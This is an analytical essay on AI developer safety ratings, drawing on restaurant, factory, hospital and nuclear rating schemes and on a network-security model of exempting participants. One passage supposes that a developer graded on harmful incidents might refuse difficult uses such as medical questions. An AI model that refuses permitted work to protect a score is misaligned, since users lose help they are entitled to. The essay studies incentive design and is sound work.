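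Restaurant grades in other cities show how a grade can lose its meaning. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego received an A, while in New York a good score did not predict a clean kitchen later. New York's system also drew inspectors away from more serious hazards to settle disputes over grades. *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections* (2020), which uses 336,208 inspections, links higher grades in Los Angeles to repeated contact between the same inspectors and restaurateurs. A body that rates four AI developers every quarter could hardly avoid such contact.

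Grades may change conduct even where customers don't respond much. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* found that New York's restaurants complied better with food safety rules after grading began, but their sales didn't clearly increase. Fines, extra inspections or embarrassment could explain the better compliance. This is mildly hopeful for rating AI developers, because customers are the people least likely to act on a grade for catastrophic risk.

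### Factories and hospitals

In 1995 Indonesia's PROPER programme began publishing ratings of how well factories controlled their water pollution. García López, Sterner and Afsah (2009), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, compared the rated factories with a control group over time. They estimated that the programme reduced two standard measures of organic water pollution by about 32%. Factories with poor records responded most. Pollution fell immediately and fell further over the next few months.

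*What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs* (Garcia, Afsah and Sterner, 2008) reports that PROPER had no rewards or penalties of its own beyond publicity. Foreign-owned companies and those in densely populated areas responded more, presumably because they had more to fear from neighbours or customers abroad. The pressure on bad performers weakened once they had taken the first steps. A rating might similarly persuade an AI developer to do the cheap parts of safety work and stop there. The programme depended on continued public funding and attention, and it collapsed in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis.

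The evidence from PROPER is encouraging, but the rated factories were not a random sample, and water pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI system. A rating may do harm when participants can influence what it measures. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on the death rates of heart surgery patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) estimated the effects using national data on elderly patients at risk of needing this surgery. Surgeons and hospitals operated on healthier people, which could improve their figures. The report cards also helped match very sick patients with hospitals better equipped to treat them. On balance, however, treatment used more resources and sicker patients had worse results. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

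A developer graded on harmful incidents might likewise refuse difficult uses, such as medical questions, that a more careful company could handle well. A grade based on safety spending avoids this temptation, but it could lead developers to choose safety projects that are easy to count over ones that reduce more risk.

### Ratings that an industry runs for itself

Some industries have tried to discipline their members without a public grade. The main trade association of the US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of safe practice, but the programme had no explicit penalties for falling short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Gamper-Rabindran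 and Finger (2013) estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, and they could join without changing their conduct.

The US nuclear industry had stronger incentives. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and gives each a grade. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Each company also knows that an accident at another company's plant could close its own. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributes much of the industry's improvement to this system. That claim is hard to test because every US nuclear operator belongs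 to INPO and the government tightened its own regulation in the same period.

One case suggests how much INPO relied on the regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Confidential grades may therefore work for AI developers if an insurer or a regulator backs them, but the public would have no way of knowing whether they worked.

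Grades also depend on who pays the person taking the measurements. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They assigned auditors at random to about half of the factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution, because the regulator could close the worst offenders and now received accurate reports.

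This is the strongest evidence of the group because factories were randomly assigned to the new arrangement. It is directly relevant to AI, where the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limit the independence of outside testing. Paying testers from a central fund and having a second team repeat some of the checks would cost little compared with a developer's budget.

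### How raters grade AI developers

The institute has published its AI Safety Index since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. They also emailed each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

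| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, December → July | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ → B− | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ → C+ | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C+ → C | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ → C− | July only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | D− → D− | Both times |
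| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | F → D− | Neither |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D+ → D | December only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F → F | Neither |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F in July | Not in July |

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C shows how little a change of grade can mean. Its score fell by 0.03, just enough to cross the cutoff at 2.3. If all seven experts had graded all six areas, lowering two or three of those 42 grades by one step would have lowered the score by about as much. Two experts had also left the panel and one had joined, and the institute had added indicators for major safety incidents and military use. A customer who dropped OpenAI because of its new grade would have been responding mostly to noise. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss as noise.

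A deeper limitation of the index as a deterrent to under-spending is that it relies mainly on what companies make public. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and must assume official reports are truthful. A developer that describes its safety work well may therefore score higher than one that does more but discloses less. Mistral complained to Axios that the index also penalises companies that let anyone download their models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

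Other raters disagree about the order below first place, so a company that dislikes one grade can usually point to a better one. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores what companies write in their safety frameworks. Its July 2025 scale ran from 0% for a principle that a framework doesn't mention to 100% for exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. That month AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that covers a wider range of practices, gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17% and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind thus scored slightly below Meta on SaferAI's scale but about four times as high as Meta on AI Lab Watch's.

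Agreement among the ratings may not be independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its grades on safety frameworks and AI Lab Watch's records for its grades on safety research. None of the three measures safety spending. AI Lab Watch's closest category, boosting safety research, makes up 14% of its score, and only two of the institute's 37 indicators concern research. A developer that wanted a better grade would have quicker ways to get one than spending more on safety.

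The narrower Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes changes that make the fall hard to interpret. The team designed a new set of indicators that year and asked 23 companies to take part, but only seven wrote reports about themselves. The team wrote reports for six more, presumably with less information. IBM scored 95, and without it the average would have been 36. Some companies did become more secretive, but part of the fall may be due to harder questions and less cooperative participants.

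### Whether a grade has changed a developer's conduct

The best evidence that ratings have changed conduct concerns disclosure. The average score on the Transparency Index rose by 21 points between its first two editions, about seven months apart. For the second edition, companies reported on themselves in response to the index's questions, and they released information they had kept private. Without the index, so many would probably not have answered these particular questions at that time. The average later fell, which suggests that companies did not keep up this disclosure.

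Meta is a possible second case. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised it to complete the survey, clarify its safety tests and share more of them. By July it had answered the survey, run more internal and external evaluations, and published a more detailed safety framework. Of the eight companies graded both times, only Meta's overall score rose. But the institute notes that Meta and others updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so Meta might have done the same without being graded.

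The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be right, but he runs the organisation behind the index, and an impact on discussions does not show that the companies changed their spending.

The more expensive recommendations have had less success. In December the institute told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to replace vague danger thresholds with measurable ones, and in July it repeated this advice to all three. In the December edition it also criticised Anthropic for leaving out a human uplift trial, an experiment on how much a model helps people cause serious harm. By July no company had run one for the flagship models under review, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Like the Indonesian factories, the companies seem to have taken the easier steps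 first. The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39.

The retreat from pledges is the clearest test of whether the index deters anything. The reviewers condemned four companies for retreating, including Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally between the two editions. Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−. Meta's also rose, OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. The experts were grading the whole framework, and Anthropic's had become more detailed and added outside reviews of its risk reports. Each expert may have judged the evidence reasonably, but a customer or government that acted only on the grade would have rewarded Anthropic in the same period that it withdrew its most demanding promise.

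The companies might have retreated further without ratings, so these retreats don't prove that ratings are useless. An effect would be hard to detect even in a careful statistical study, because there are only nine companies and all are graded at once. A rating body could test for one by announcing which practices it will grade next year and which the year after, then checking whether companies improve the first group sooner. So far, there is some evidence that ratings lead developers to publish more, but no public evidence that a grade has made any developer spend more on safety.

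### Developers that refuse to take part

A developer can also avoid a low grade by refusing to let anyone measure its safety spending. Economists have a hopeful argument that this won't work. Suppose four developers spend 10%, 8%, 6% and 4% on safety, and customers assume that any silent developer spends the average of those that stay silent. If all are silent, customers assume 7%, so the developers at 10% and 8% gain by revealing their figures. Customers then assume 5% for the remaining two, so the developer at 6% gains by revealing its figure too. Only the developer at 4% has nothing to gain, so customers can infer from its silence that it spends the least.

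The argument requires proof to be easy to provide and customers to notice when it is missing. Los Angeles fitted it fairly well. Hygiene improved almost as much where displaying grades was voluntary as where it was compulsory, though Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory. But *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, agreed to publish their grades online after only 58% of inspections. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to publish. Most plausibly, they relied on their reputations and left weaker restaurants to prove themselves. A well-known AI developer could stay silent for the same reason, so silence would be a poor sign of low spending, and developers that did spend little could stay silent without standing out.

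In the running example, even a compliant developer loses 0.14 per period to false alarms, so it would avoid measurement if refusing carried no penalty. An under-spending developer faces a 50% chance of losing 1.39, so refusing saves it about 0.69 on average. The penalty for refusal must therefore be at least 0.69 in the next period, or a developer will do better by refusing and under-spending than by complying. Treating every refusal as a low grade would more than meet this condition, provided that customers and governments did the same.

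The AI Safety Index falls far short of that. Answering its survey is one of ten indicators in one of six areas. If the indicators counted equally, going from full marks to none on this one would lower a company's overall score by about 0.07, so a company whose honest answers would look bad does better not to answer. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of its December edition, Cumming (2025) called five companies' participation a win for transparency. Five took part again in July, with Meta in place of xAI. Silence is also ambiguous, since a company might refuse to answer because it distrusts a rater that also campaigns on AI risk.

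Raters can partly solve the problem by grading companies without their help, as the institute does for all nine and the Transparency Index did for six. Even so, ten of the 23 companies the Transparency Index approached received no score. For safety spending, there is too little outside evidence to replace access to a developer's records. A government that wanted a rating of spending to work could make taking part a condition of selling to it, so that a developer that refused would lose at least those sales.

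## When exempting some participants lowers total cost: the argument from network security

The same penalty hurts some participants more than others. Suppose a library must charge every borrower the same fine for a late book. It needs a high fine to deter its richest borrower, but if it sometimes records punctual returns as late, students who return their books on time will pay that fine too. The library may do better to let the richest borrower keep books as long as they like and set a lower fine for everyone else.

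Xu and colleagues make this argument about separately run computer networks that can filter their outgoing traffic for malware. They treat a network as exempt when the rating agency releases it from the recommended spending.

### Why a uniform penalty can favour exemption

In their protocol, the agency recommends the same reduced filtering for traffic sent to any low-rated network, so a low rating hurts a network in proportion to the traffic it receives. Suppose two networks would each save 0.3 by not filtering, but one receives 20 units of traffic and the other receives 2. To persuade the smaller network to filter, the agency must set the penalty per unit of traffic ten times as high as the larger network needs. Because measurements are sometimes wrong, the larger network occasionally suffers this higher penalty on all 20 units even though it filters.

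If the agency exempts the smaller network, it can cut the penalty to a tenth, but everyone who receives traffic from the exempt network gets more malware. Exemption also weakens the penalty on that network's neighbours, because a network that doesn't filter can't treat a low-rated neighbour worse than a high-rated one.

Xu and colleagues account for this last effect with a quantity they call critical traffic, *ν*. Each network in the group that the agency asks to filter receives some traffic from the other networks in that group, and *ν* is the smallest of these amounts. The mildest penalty that deters every member is inversely proportional to *ν*.

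In the paper's simulations, 30% of unfiltered traffic and 5% of fully filtered traffic contains malware, and each unit that contains malware costs 1 to clean up. The total cost per unit of time is then

0.05·*M* + (*g·c*/*ν*)·*M* + 0.3·*M*′ + *n·c*,

where *n* networks filter at a cost of *c* each, *M* is the traffic they send, *M*′ is the traffic that exempt networks send, and *g* is the efficiency-loss factor, which rises with measurement error and impatience. The second term is the cost of mistaken penalties. An exemption moves traffic from *M* to *M*′, which adds 0.25 per unit in malware, and it saves one network's filtering cost. It can lower the total only if it also raises *ν* enough to make mistaken penalties much cheaper.

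### Four networks in a square

Two examples in the paper show that exempting the least exposed network doesn't always raise critical traffic. Four networks form a square. Network 1 exchanges *a* units of traffic in each direction with networks 2 and 4, and network 3 exchanges *b* units with the same two.

When *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, network 1 receives 4 units of filtered traffic, networks 2 and 4 receive 5 each, and network 3 receives 6. The critical traffic is 4. If the agency exempted network 1, networks 2 and 4 would each receive only 3 units, and the agency would have to make the penalty a third harsher. No smaller group of networks has higher critical traffic than all four together, which Xu and colleagues call the maximal critical traffic property.

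When *a* falls to 1, network 1 receives only 2 units. Exempting that network raises the critical traffic from 2 to 3, so the collection lacks the property and the agency can cut the penalty by a third.

Even then, exemption may not be worthwhile. With a filtering cost of 0.3, the formula gives a total of 2.0 + 2.4*g* if all four networks filter and 2.2 + 1.4*g* if network 1 is exempt, so exemption lowers the total only when *g* exceeds 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9 over one rating period, *g* exceeds 0.2 when the agency's error rate is above about 13%. Above 17%, the agency must exempt network 1, because even a complete lack of filtering would not deter it from under-investing.

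### When everyone should filter

Xu and colleagues prove that full participation is best in two situations. One is when errors are rare. An exemption can save at most the entire cost of mistaken penalties, and it adds at least the cost of the extra malware from the network that sends the least, minus that network's filtering cost. If the most it can save is less than the least it can add, no exemption lowers total cost. In the second square, these amounts are 2.4*g* and 0.2, so the argument rules out exemption when *g* is below 0.083, which corresponds to an error rate below about 6.5%. The true limit on the error rate is higher, at 13%, because exempting network 1 saves only part of the cost of mistaken penalties.

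The published version of this condition leaves out a division by *c*. The slip makes the condition stricter than necessary when *c* is below 1, as it is in all the simulations, but too lax when *c* is above 1.

The other situation is when the collection has the maximal critical traffic property. Any exemption then saves only the filtering cost, because the penalty stays at least as harsh and more malware gets through. The theorem also requires that the harm prevented by each network's filtering exceed the cost of that filtering plus the mistaken penalties on the traffic the network sends.

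Many simple layouts have the property if every link carries the same traffic. In a ring, or when every network is linked to every other, all networks are equally exposed, and removing one leaves its neighbours less exposed. In a line, the two networks at the ends are the least exposed, but removing one only makes its neighbour the new end. The same reasoning applies to stars and trees.

### Finding the best exemptions by deletion

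If a collection lacks the property, the agency has to work out which networks to exempt. The number of possible groups grows quickly, from 64 with six networks to more than four million with 22. Xu and colleagues' deletion algorithm needs at most one step per network. It starts with every network filtering, removes the one that receives the least traffic from the others, recalculates what the rest receive, and repeats. The agency then picks the group with the lowest total cost from those the algorithm produced.

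In their six-network example, network 1 receives 2 units, all from network 2. Network 2 receives 5, and the other four receive between 15 and 25.

| Networks asked to filter | Critical traffic | Published total cost | Cost by the formula, with *g* at 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 2 | 7.58 | 8.60 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 6.98 | 8.00 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 14 | 6.74 | 7.75 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 14 | More than 6.74 | 11.1 |
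| 4, 6 | 12 | More than 6.74 | 16.3 |

Exempting network 1 helps a little. Exempting network 2 as well raises the critical traffic from 3 to 14 and almost eliminates the cost of mistaken penalties. Exempting network 3 too would not help, because network 5 would lose so much filtered traffic that the critical traffic would stay at 14, so the best plan exempts only networks 1 and 2.

The published totals don't match the paper's formula. Under the stated malware rates and filtering cost, exempting networks 1 and 2 would cost 7.45 even if the agency never made a mistake. With a loss factor of 0.17, the formula gives totals for the first three plans each about 1 higher than the published ones, so the published figures seem to be missing a constant. The ranking is the same with either set of totals.

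The ranking depends on how accurate the agency is. By the formula, the agency should exempt nobody if *g* is below 0.043, only network 1 if *g* is between 0.043 and 0.135, and both networks if *g* is higher. With a discount factor of 0.9, these two limits correspond to error rates of about 3.6% and 9.8%.

The algorithm can safely ignore every group that it doesn't pass through. Just before it deletes the first member of any such group, the remaining networks include the whole group and at least one other network. That member is the least exposed of all the remaining networks, and it would receive no more filtered traffic in the smaller group than in the larger one. The smaller group therefore needs a penalty at least as harsh and has fewer networks filtering, so it costs more.

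### A core, a periphery and a threshold of 22

Parts of the Internet have a core of well-connected networks and a periphery of local networks, each connected to the core. Xu and colleagues show that in this layout, whether to exempt the periphery depends on the total number of networks.

Suppose *K* core networks all exchange traffic with each other, and each also exchanges traffic with its own single peripheral network, for a total of 2*K* networks. Every link carries 4 units in each direction. If every network filters, the critical traffic is 4, because that is all a peripheral network receives. If only the core networks filter, the critical traffic is 4(*K* − 1), which grows with the number of core networks.

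Exempting a peripheral network lets 4 units of traffic go unfiltered, which costs 1 in extra malware, and saves 0.3 in filtering. The net cost is 0.7. Mistaken penalties cost *g·c·K*(*K* + 1) in total if everyone filters and *g·c·K*²/(*K* − 1) if only the core does. Dividing the difference by the *K* exempt networks gives the condition for exempting the whole periphery:

*g·c*·[*K* − 1/(*K* − 1)] > 0.7.

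The paper's simulation uses a discount rate β of 0.2 and an error parameter *w* of 0.4. At the best rating period, the loss factor is e × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 0.217. When *c* is 0.3, the expression in square brackets must exceed 10.7. It equals 9.9 when *K* is 10 and 10.9 when *K* is 11. Exemption therefore becomes worthwhile at 22 networks, the threshold Xu and colleagues report.

Exempting only part of the periphery would be a mistake. With 22 networks, exempting ten of the eleven peripheral ones would raise the total cost by 6.3, because the last one would still require the harsh penalty. Exempting the last one too would then lower the cost by 6.5. The net saving is only about 0.12 out of 41.6. With 40 networks, it grows to 12 out of 123.

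A saving as small as 0.12 could easily vanish if traffic moved. The model holds each network's traffic fixed, but Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal regulation with exemptions*, points out that exempting small firms channels more of the harmful activity to them, so they may cause a disproportionate share of the harm. In the 22-network example, if spam senders moved half a unit of traffic, out of 528, from the core to the periphery, the extra malware would cancel the saving. With 40 networks, cancelling the saving would take a shift of about 3% of all traffic.

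### What changes if penalties can differ

So far, every low-rated network has faced the same quality of filtering. In the 22-network example, under the penalty that deters the periphery, an extra 24% of a low-rated network's traffic contains malware. A peripheral network receives 4 units of traffic and loses 0.95 per unit of time while its rating is low, which is just enough to deter it. A core network receives 44 units and loses 10.4, about eleven times as much as necessary.

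Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the agency could recommend a different filtering quality for each receiver. They accept that this might work better but set it aside because it would make the system much more complex. They don't work out how it would affect exemptions, but the answer follows from their model.

Let *ν*ᵢ be the traffic that network *i* receives from networks that filter, ε the error rate and δ the discount factor over one rating period. The mildest penalty that deters this network raises its malware rate by *c*/(δ(1 − 2ε)*ν*ᵢ). The network suffers that increase on *ν*ᵢ units of traffic, so *ν*ᵢ cancels, and it loses *c*/(δ(1 − 2ε)) while its rating is low. A compliant network has a low rating a fraction ε of the time, so mistakes cost it

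ε·*c*/(δ(1 − 2ε)) = *g·c*

on average, however much traffic it receives. The total cost of the collection becomes

0.05·*M* + 0.3·*M*′ + *n*·(1 + *g*)·*c*.

One network's exposure no longer affects another's penalty, so the agency can consider each network separately. It should ask a network to filter if preventing the resulting malware is worth at least (1 + *g*)*c*. For a peripheral network in the example, this benefit is 1, and filtering costs 0.37, including mistaken penalties. The comparison is the same whether the collection has 22 networks or 22,000, so the size threshold disappears.

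| Networks | Uniform penalty, all filter | Uniform penalty, only the core filters | Tailored penalties, all filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 35.2 | 35.7 | 29.3 |
| 22 | 41.6 | 41.5 | 34.4 |
| 40 | 123.4 | 111.4 | 98.6 |

With 22 networks, exempting the periphery eliminates almost none of the waste from the uniform penalty, but with 40 it eliminates nearly half. In the six-network example, the best exemptions also eliminate less than half. With a loss factor of 0.17, they reduce total cost from 8.60 to 7.75, while tailored penalties would reduce it to 6.61 with all six networks filtering.

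The agency could also answer the objection about complexity by keeping one penalty for every low-rated network and varying how often it lowers a rating. Xu, Song and van der Schaar (2013), in *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents*, do this for agents who share their observations with neighbours at a cost to themselves. After a bad measurement, the probability that an agent loses its high rating is the cost of sharing divided by the discounted benefit the agent gets from its neighbours. Agents that benefit more therefore lose their high rating less often. This formula is exact for error-free measurement, but with errors the probability has to be somewhat higher.

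If the agency applied this idea to the 22 networks, it would lower a core network's rating after only one in eleven bad measurements and a peripheral network's after every one. Each would again lose *g·c* on average, and their neighbours would still need only two filter settings. The small networks might well complain of favouritism. The agency would also need to know how much traffic each network receives, but it needs the same information to decide whom to exempt.

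The 2013 paper also varies how much each agent is asked to share, which avoids the choice between full participation and exemption. In one example, a central agent exchanges observations with three others. The plan with the greatest total benefit would require the central agent to give much more than it gets, so it would refuse, and sharing would collapse. If the central agent is asked to share less and the others more, all four participate, and the total benefit is only about 3.5% below the maximum.

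Patient participants might even avoid part of the *g·c* if the agency also varied its penalties with the history of ratings, as Xiao and van der Schaar's online platform does.

### Who should still be exempt

With tailored penalties, two reasons remain to exempt a network. Its filtering may do too little good, or the agency may have no penalty large enough to make the network filter.

The first reason applies when the malware a network would prevent is worth less than (1 + *g*)*c*. At the prices in the 22-network example, a network that sends less than 1.2 units of traffic should not filter even if measurement is perfect, because filtering costs 0.3 and prevents less than 0.3 worth of malware. Measurement errors raise this limit only to about 1.46 units. Errors alone therefore justify exempting only networks that send between 1.2 and 1.46 units, a far narrower case for exemption than there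 appeared to be under the uniform penalty.

The second reason depends on the traffic a network receives. At worst, its neighbours stop filtering, and it loses 0.25 per unit of traffic. In the 22-network example, this deters a network only if it receives at least 3.8 units from networks that filter. Publishing ratings more often could lower that minimum to about 2.5 but would also increase the agency's errors.

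A network that sends as much traffic as it receives should be exempt only for the second reason. The smallest loss that deters it, *c*/(δ(1 − 2ε)), is never less than (1 + *g*)*c*, so if the agency can deter such a network, having it filter is worth the cost. All of the paper's numerical examples have symmetric traffic, so with tailored penalties, none of them would justify exempting a network that the agency could deter.

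A shared rating schedule can still make one network's exposure matter to the others. Suppose one network exchanges only 2.8 units with the rest. To deter it, the agency would have to publish ratings about every three units of time instead of every five, which would raise everyone's expected loss by about a tenth. Exempting it would lower the total cost if there were at least about 48 other networks. The agency could avoid this by rating that network on a separate schedule.

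If the agency exempts a network that no penalty can deter, others may become impossible to deter too. Suppose that in the six-network example the agency is wrong a third of the time and the discount factor is 0.9, so that a network can be deterred only if it receives at least 4 units of traffic from networks that filter. Network 1 receives only 2, so the agency exempts it. This reduces Network 2's filtered traffic from 5 units to 3, so the agency can no longer deter it either. The other four still receive at least 14 units each.

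Graph theorists call a group like these four a weighted core. *Fast Enumeration of Minimal Removable Sets in Monotone Systems* (2026) defines it as the largest group in which every member's links to other members add up to at least a given weight. *Generalized Cores* shows that one can find this group by repeatedly deleting any member that falls short, in any order, so the agency reaches the same list of exemptions wherever it starts. It may want to keep a network whose own filtering is barely worthwhile if a neighbour would otherwise fall below the minimum.

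Exempting a network because its filtering does little good causes little harm to others, but a network exempted because no penalty can deter it may be among the most harmful. For example, a hosting company might send 50 units of traffic and receive only 2. Filtering its traffic would cost 0.3 and prevent 12.5 in malware costs, but because the company receives so little, its neighbours have almost no traffic to withhold as a penalty. Exempting it would spare the agency a recommendation that the company would ignore, but would not reduce the malware.

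The same difficulty arises with fines. Basu and Dixit (2017) argue in *Too Small to Regulate* that limited liability makes it harder to impose severe enough penalties in industries of many small firms. They conclude that a few large corporations may be easier to hold to safety or environmental standards, although this has to be weighed against the usual benefits of competition.

When penalties can't reach a participant, the others could pay it to invest. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, find that tax schemes are most useful when participants who depend heavily on others' security pay those whose investments matter most. But they prove that no such scheme can guarantee the best investments, voluntary participation and a balanced budget together, because anyone who stays out still benefits from everyone else's security. Outgoing filters partly avoid this problem, because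 the hosting company could filter only the traffic it sends to networks that pay.

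## Whether the case for exemption holds for frontier AI developers

A computer network's exposure is the filtered traffic it receives, while an AI developer's is what it would lose if everyone willing to act on a low grade did so at once. These losses could include business from customers who care about safety, government contracts, affordable insurance and access to other developers' safety research.

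Shared research comes closest to filtered traffic, because developers can withhold it from one company and keep sharing it with the rest. They might stop warning a low-rated developer about new kinds of attack, but that would make its systems less safe. Losing customers, contracts or insurance doesn't have this drawback. But a government contract adds to exposure only if the government would cancel it over a low grade, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract for insisting on limits.

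### Which developers have little to lose

| Hypothetical developer | What a low grade could cost it | Exposure | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier to businesses | Contracts with companies that can switch | High | High if its models are among the most capable |
| Consumer platform with captive users | A few advertisers, since users stay for their friends and stored data | Low | High, because its mistakes reach many people |
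| Publisher of open-weight models | Support contracts, since anyone can still download the models | Low | High, because users can remove safeguards and nobody can recall a copy |
| State-backed company | Foreign sales, which its government can replace | Low unless its own government acts | High if it is near the frontier |
| Small entrant | Investors and first customers | Large for its size, small in total | Low until it catches up |

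The platform, the publisher and the state-backed company all have low exposure and high risk. A rule that exempted the least exposed developers would leave out these three but still cover the business supplier, whose customers already give it a reason to be careful.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index hints at this pattern. It attributes the grades of the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. Such companies probably care more about their own government's demands than about a foreign organisation's grade.

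A developer's size is a poor guide to its exposure. *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) studies firms that try to keep prices high while seeing only their own prices and sales. Rivals find the smallest firm's cheating hardest to detect, because it changes their sales the least. A larger leading firm weakens the punishment, because a price war against a dominant firm is less fierce. A rating body avoids the detection problem by measuring each developer separately, but it can't do much about a developer so dominant that its customers have no alternative.

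### Exempting one of four developers

Suppose three of the developers in the running example sell to businesses, and each would lose 5 if all its customers left for one period. The fourth publishes open-weight models and would lose at most 1.5. A low grade deters under-spending only if the developer loses at least 1.39 from it. Suppose also that every low-rated developer loses the same share of its business. That share must be 93% to deter the open-weight developer, and each of the other three then loses 4.6 after a false alarm. If the rating body exempts the open-weight developer from the recommended spending, a share of 28% is enough to deter the others.

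| Response to a low grade | Group's gain from compliance | Cost of mistaken penalties | Total per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% of business leaves, nobody exempt | 4 | 1.53 | 2.47 |
| 28% of business leaves, publisher exempt | 3 | 0.42 | 2.58 |
| 28% leaves a supplier, 93% leaves the publisher | 4 | 0.56 | 3.44 |

Exemption raises the total by only 0.11. The table leaves out harm to the public, so if the publisher's compliance is worth more than 0.11 per period to outsiders, exempting it does more harm than good. The table also counts every lost contract as a loss to the whole industry. If half the lost business moved to the other developers, exemption would avoid 0.56 in mistaken penalties, less than the 1 it gives up in compliance.

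The case for exemption would be stronger in an industry with many suppliers, because each additional business supplier adds about 0.32 to what exemption saves. Frontier AI has few developers, so buyers could reasonably treat each one differently.

When penalties are tailored, the same two grounds for exemption remain as for networks. A small entrant's compliance may do too little good, and there may be no available penalty large enough to deter a state-backed company or an open-weight publisher.

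### When one developer can undo the others' work

All of this assumes that harm adds up, so that each compliant developer reduces the total by the same amount. *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, compares this case with two others. If each family on a low-lying island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch, the weakest link. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough, so only the best shot matters.

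Suppose full compliance is worth 8 to the four developers together, as in the running example, and each pays 1 to comply. Their total payoff then depends on how their efforts combine.

| Developers that comply | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If overall safety depends on the developer that does the least, exempting one developer turns a gain of 4 into a loss of 3, because the others pay for protection that no longer works. If it depends only on the best effort, the rating body should exempt everyone except the developer that does safety work best.

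When safety depends on the weakest link, the purpose of a rating also shifts from penalizing under-spending to reassuring each developer that the others will comply. A developer that is sure the other three will comply gets a payoff of 1 from complying and 0 from under-spending, so it needs no penalty. If it is unsure, complying is the better choice only if it thinks each of the others is at least 79% likely to comply. Published grades could give it that confidence, but an announced exemption would remove it.

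Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) describes a similar problem for airlines. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from one that doesn't. Suppose screening costs 1 and would prevent expected losses of 1.2 if there were no other danger. If there is a one-in-four chance that a transferred bag will destroy the plane anyway, screening prevents losses of only 0.9, which is less than it costs, so the airline stops screening too.

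AI accidents most closely fit the case in which the developers' individual risks add up. Suppose there are four developers, and each has a 0.25% chance per year of causing a disaster if it complies and a 0.5% chance if it under-spends. If the accidents are independent, exempting one developer raises the total annual risk from about 1% to about 1.25%, which is still well below the risk of about 2% if nobody complied.

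Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because people who want help with an attack can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose a compliant developer stops 90% of attempts and an exempt one stops 50%. If attackers choose among four developers at random, one exemption doubles their success rate from 10% to 20%. If they know which developer is exempt, as they would from a public list of exemptions, the rate rises to 50%.

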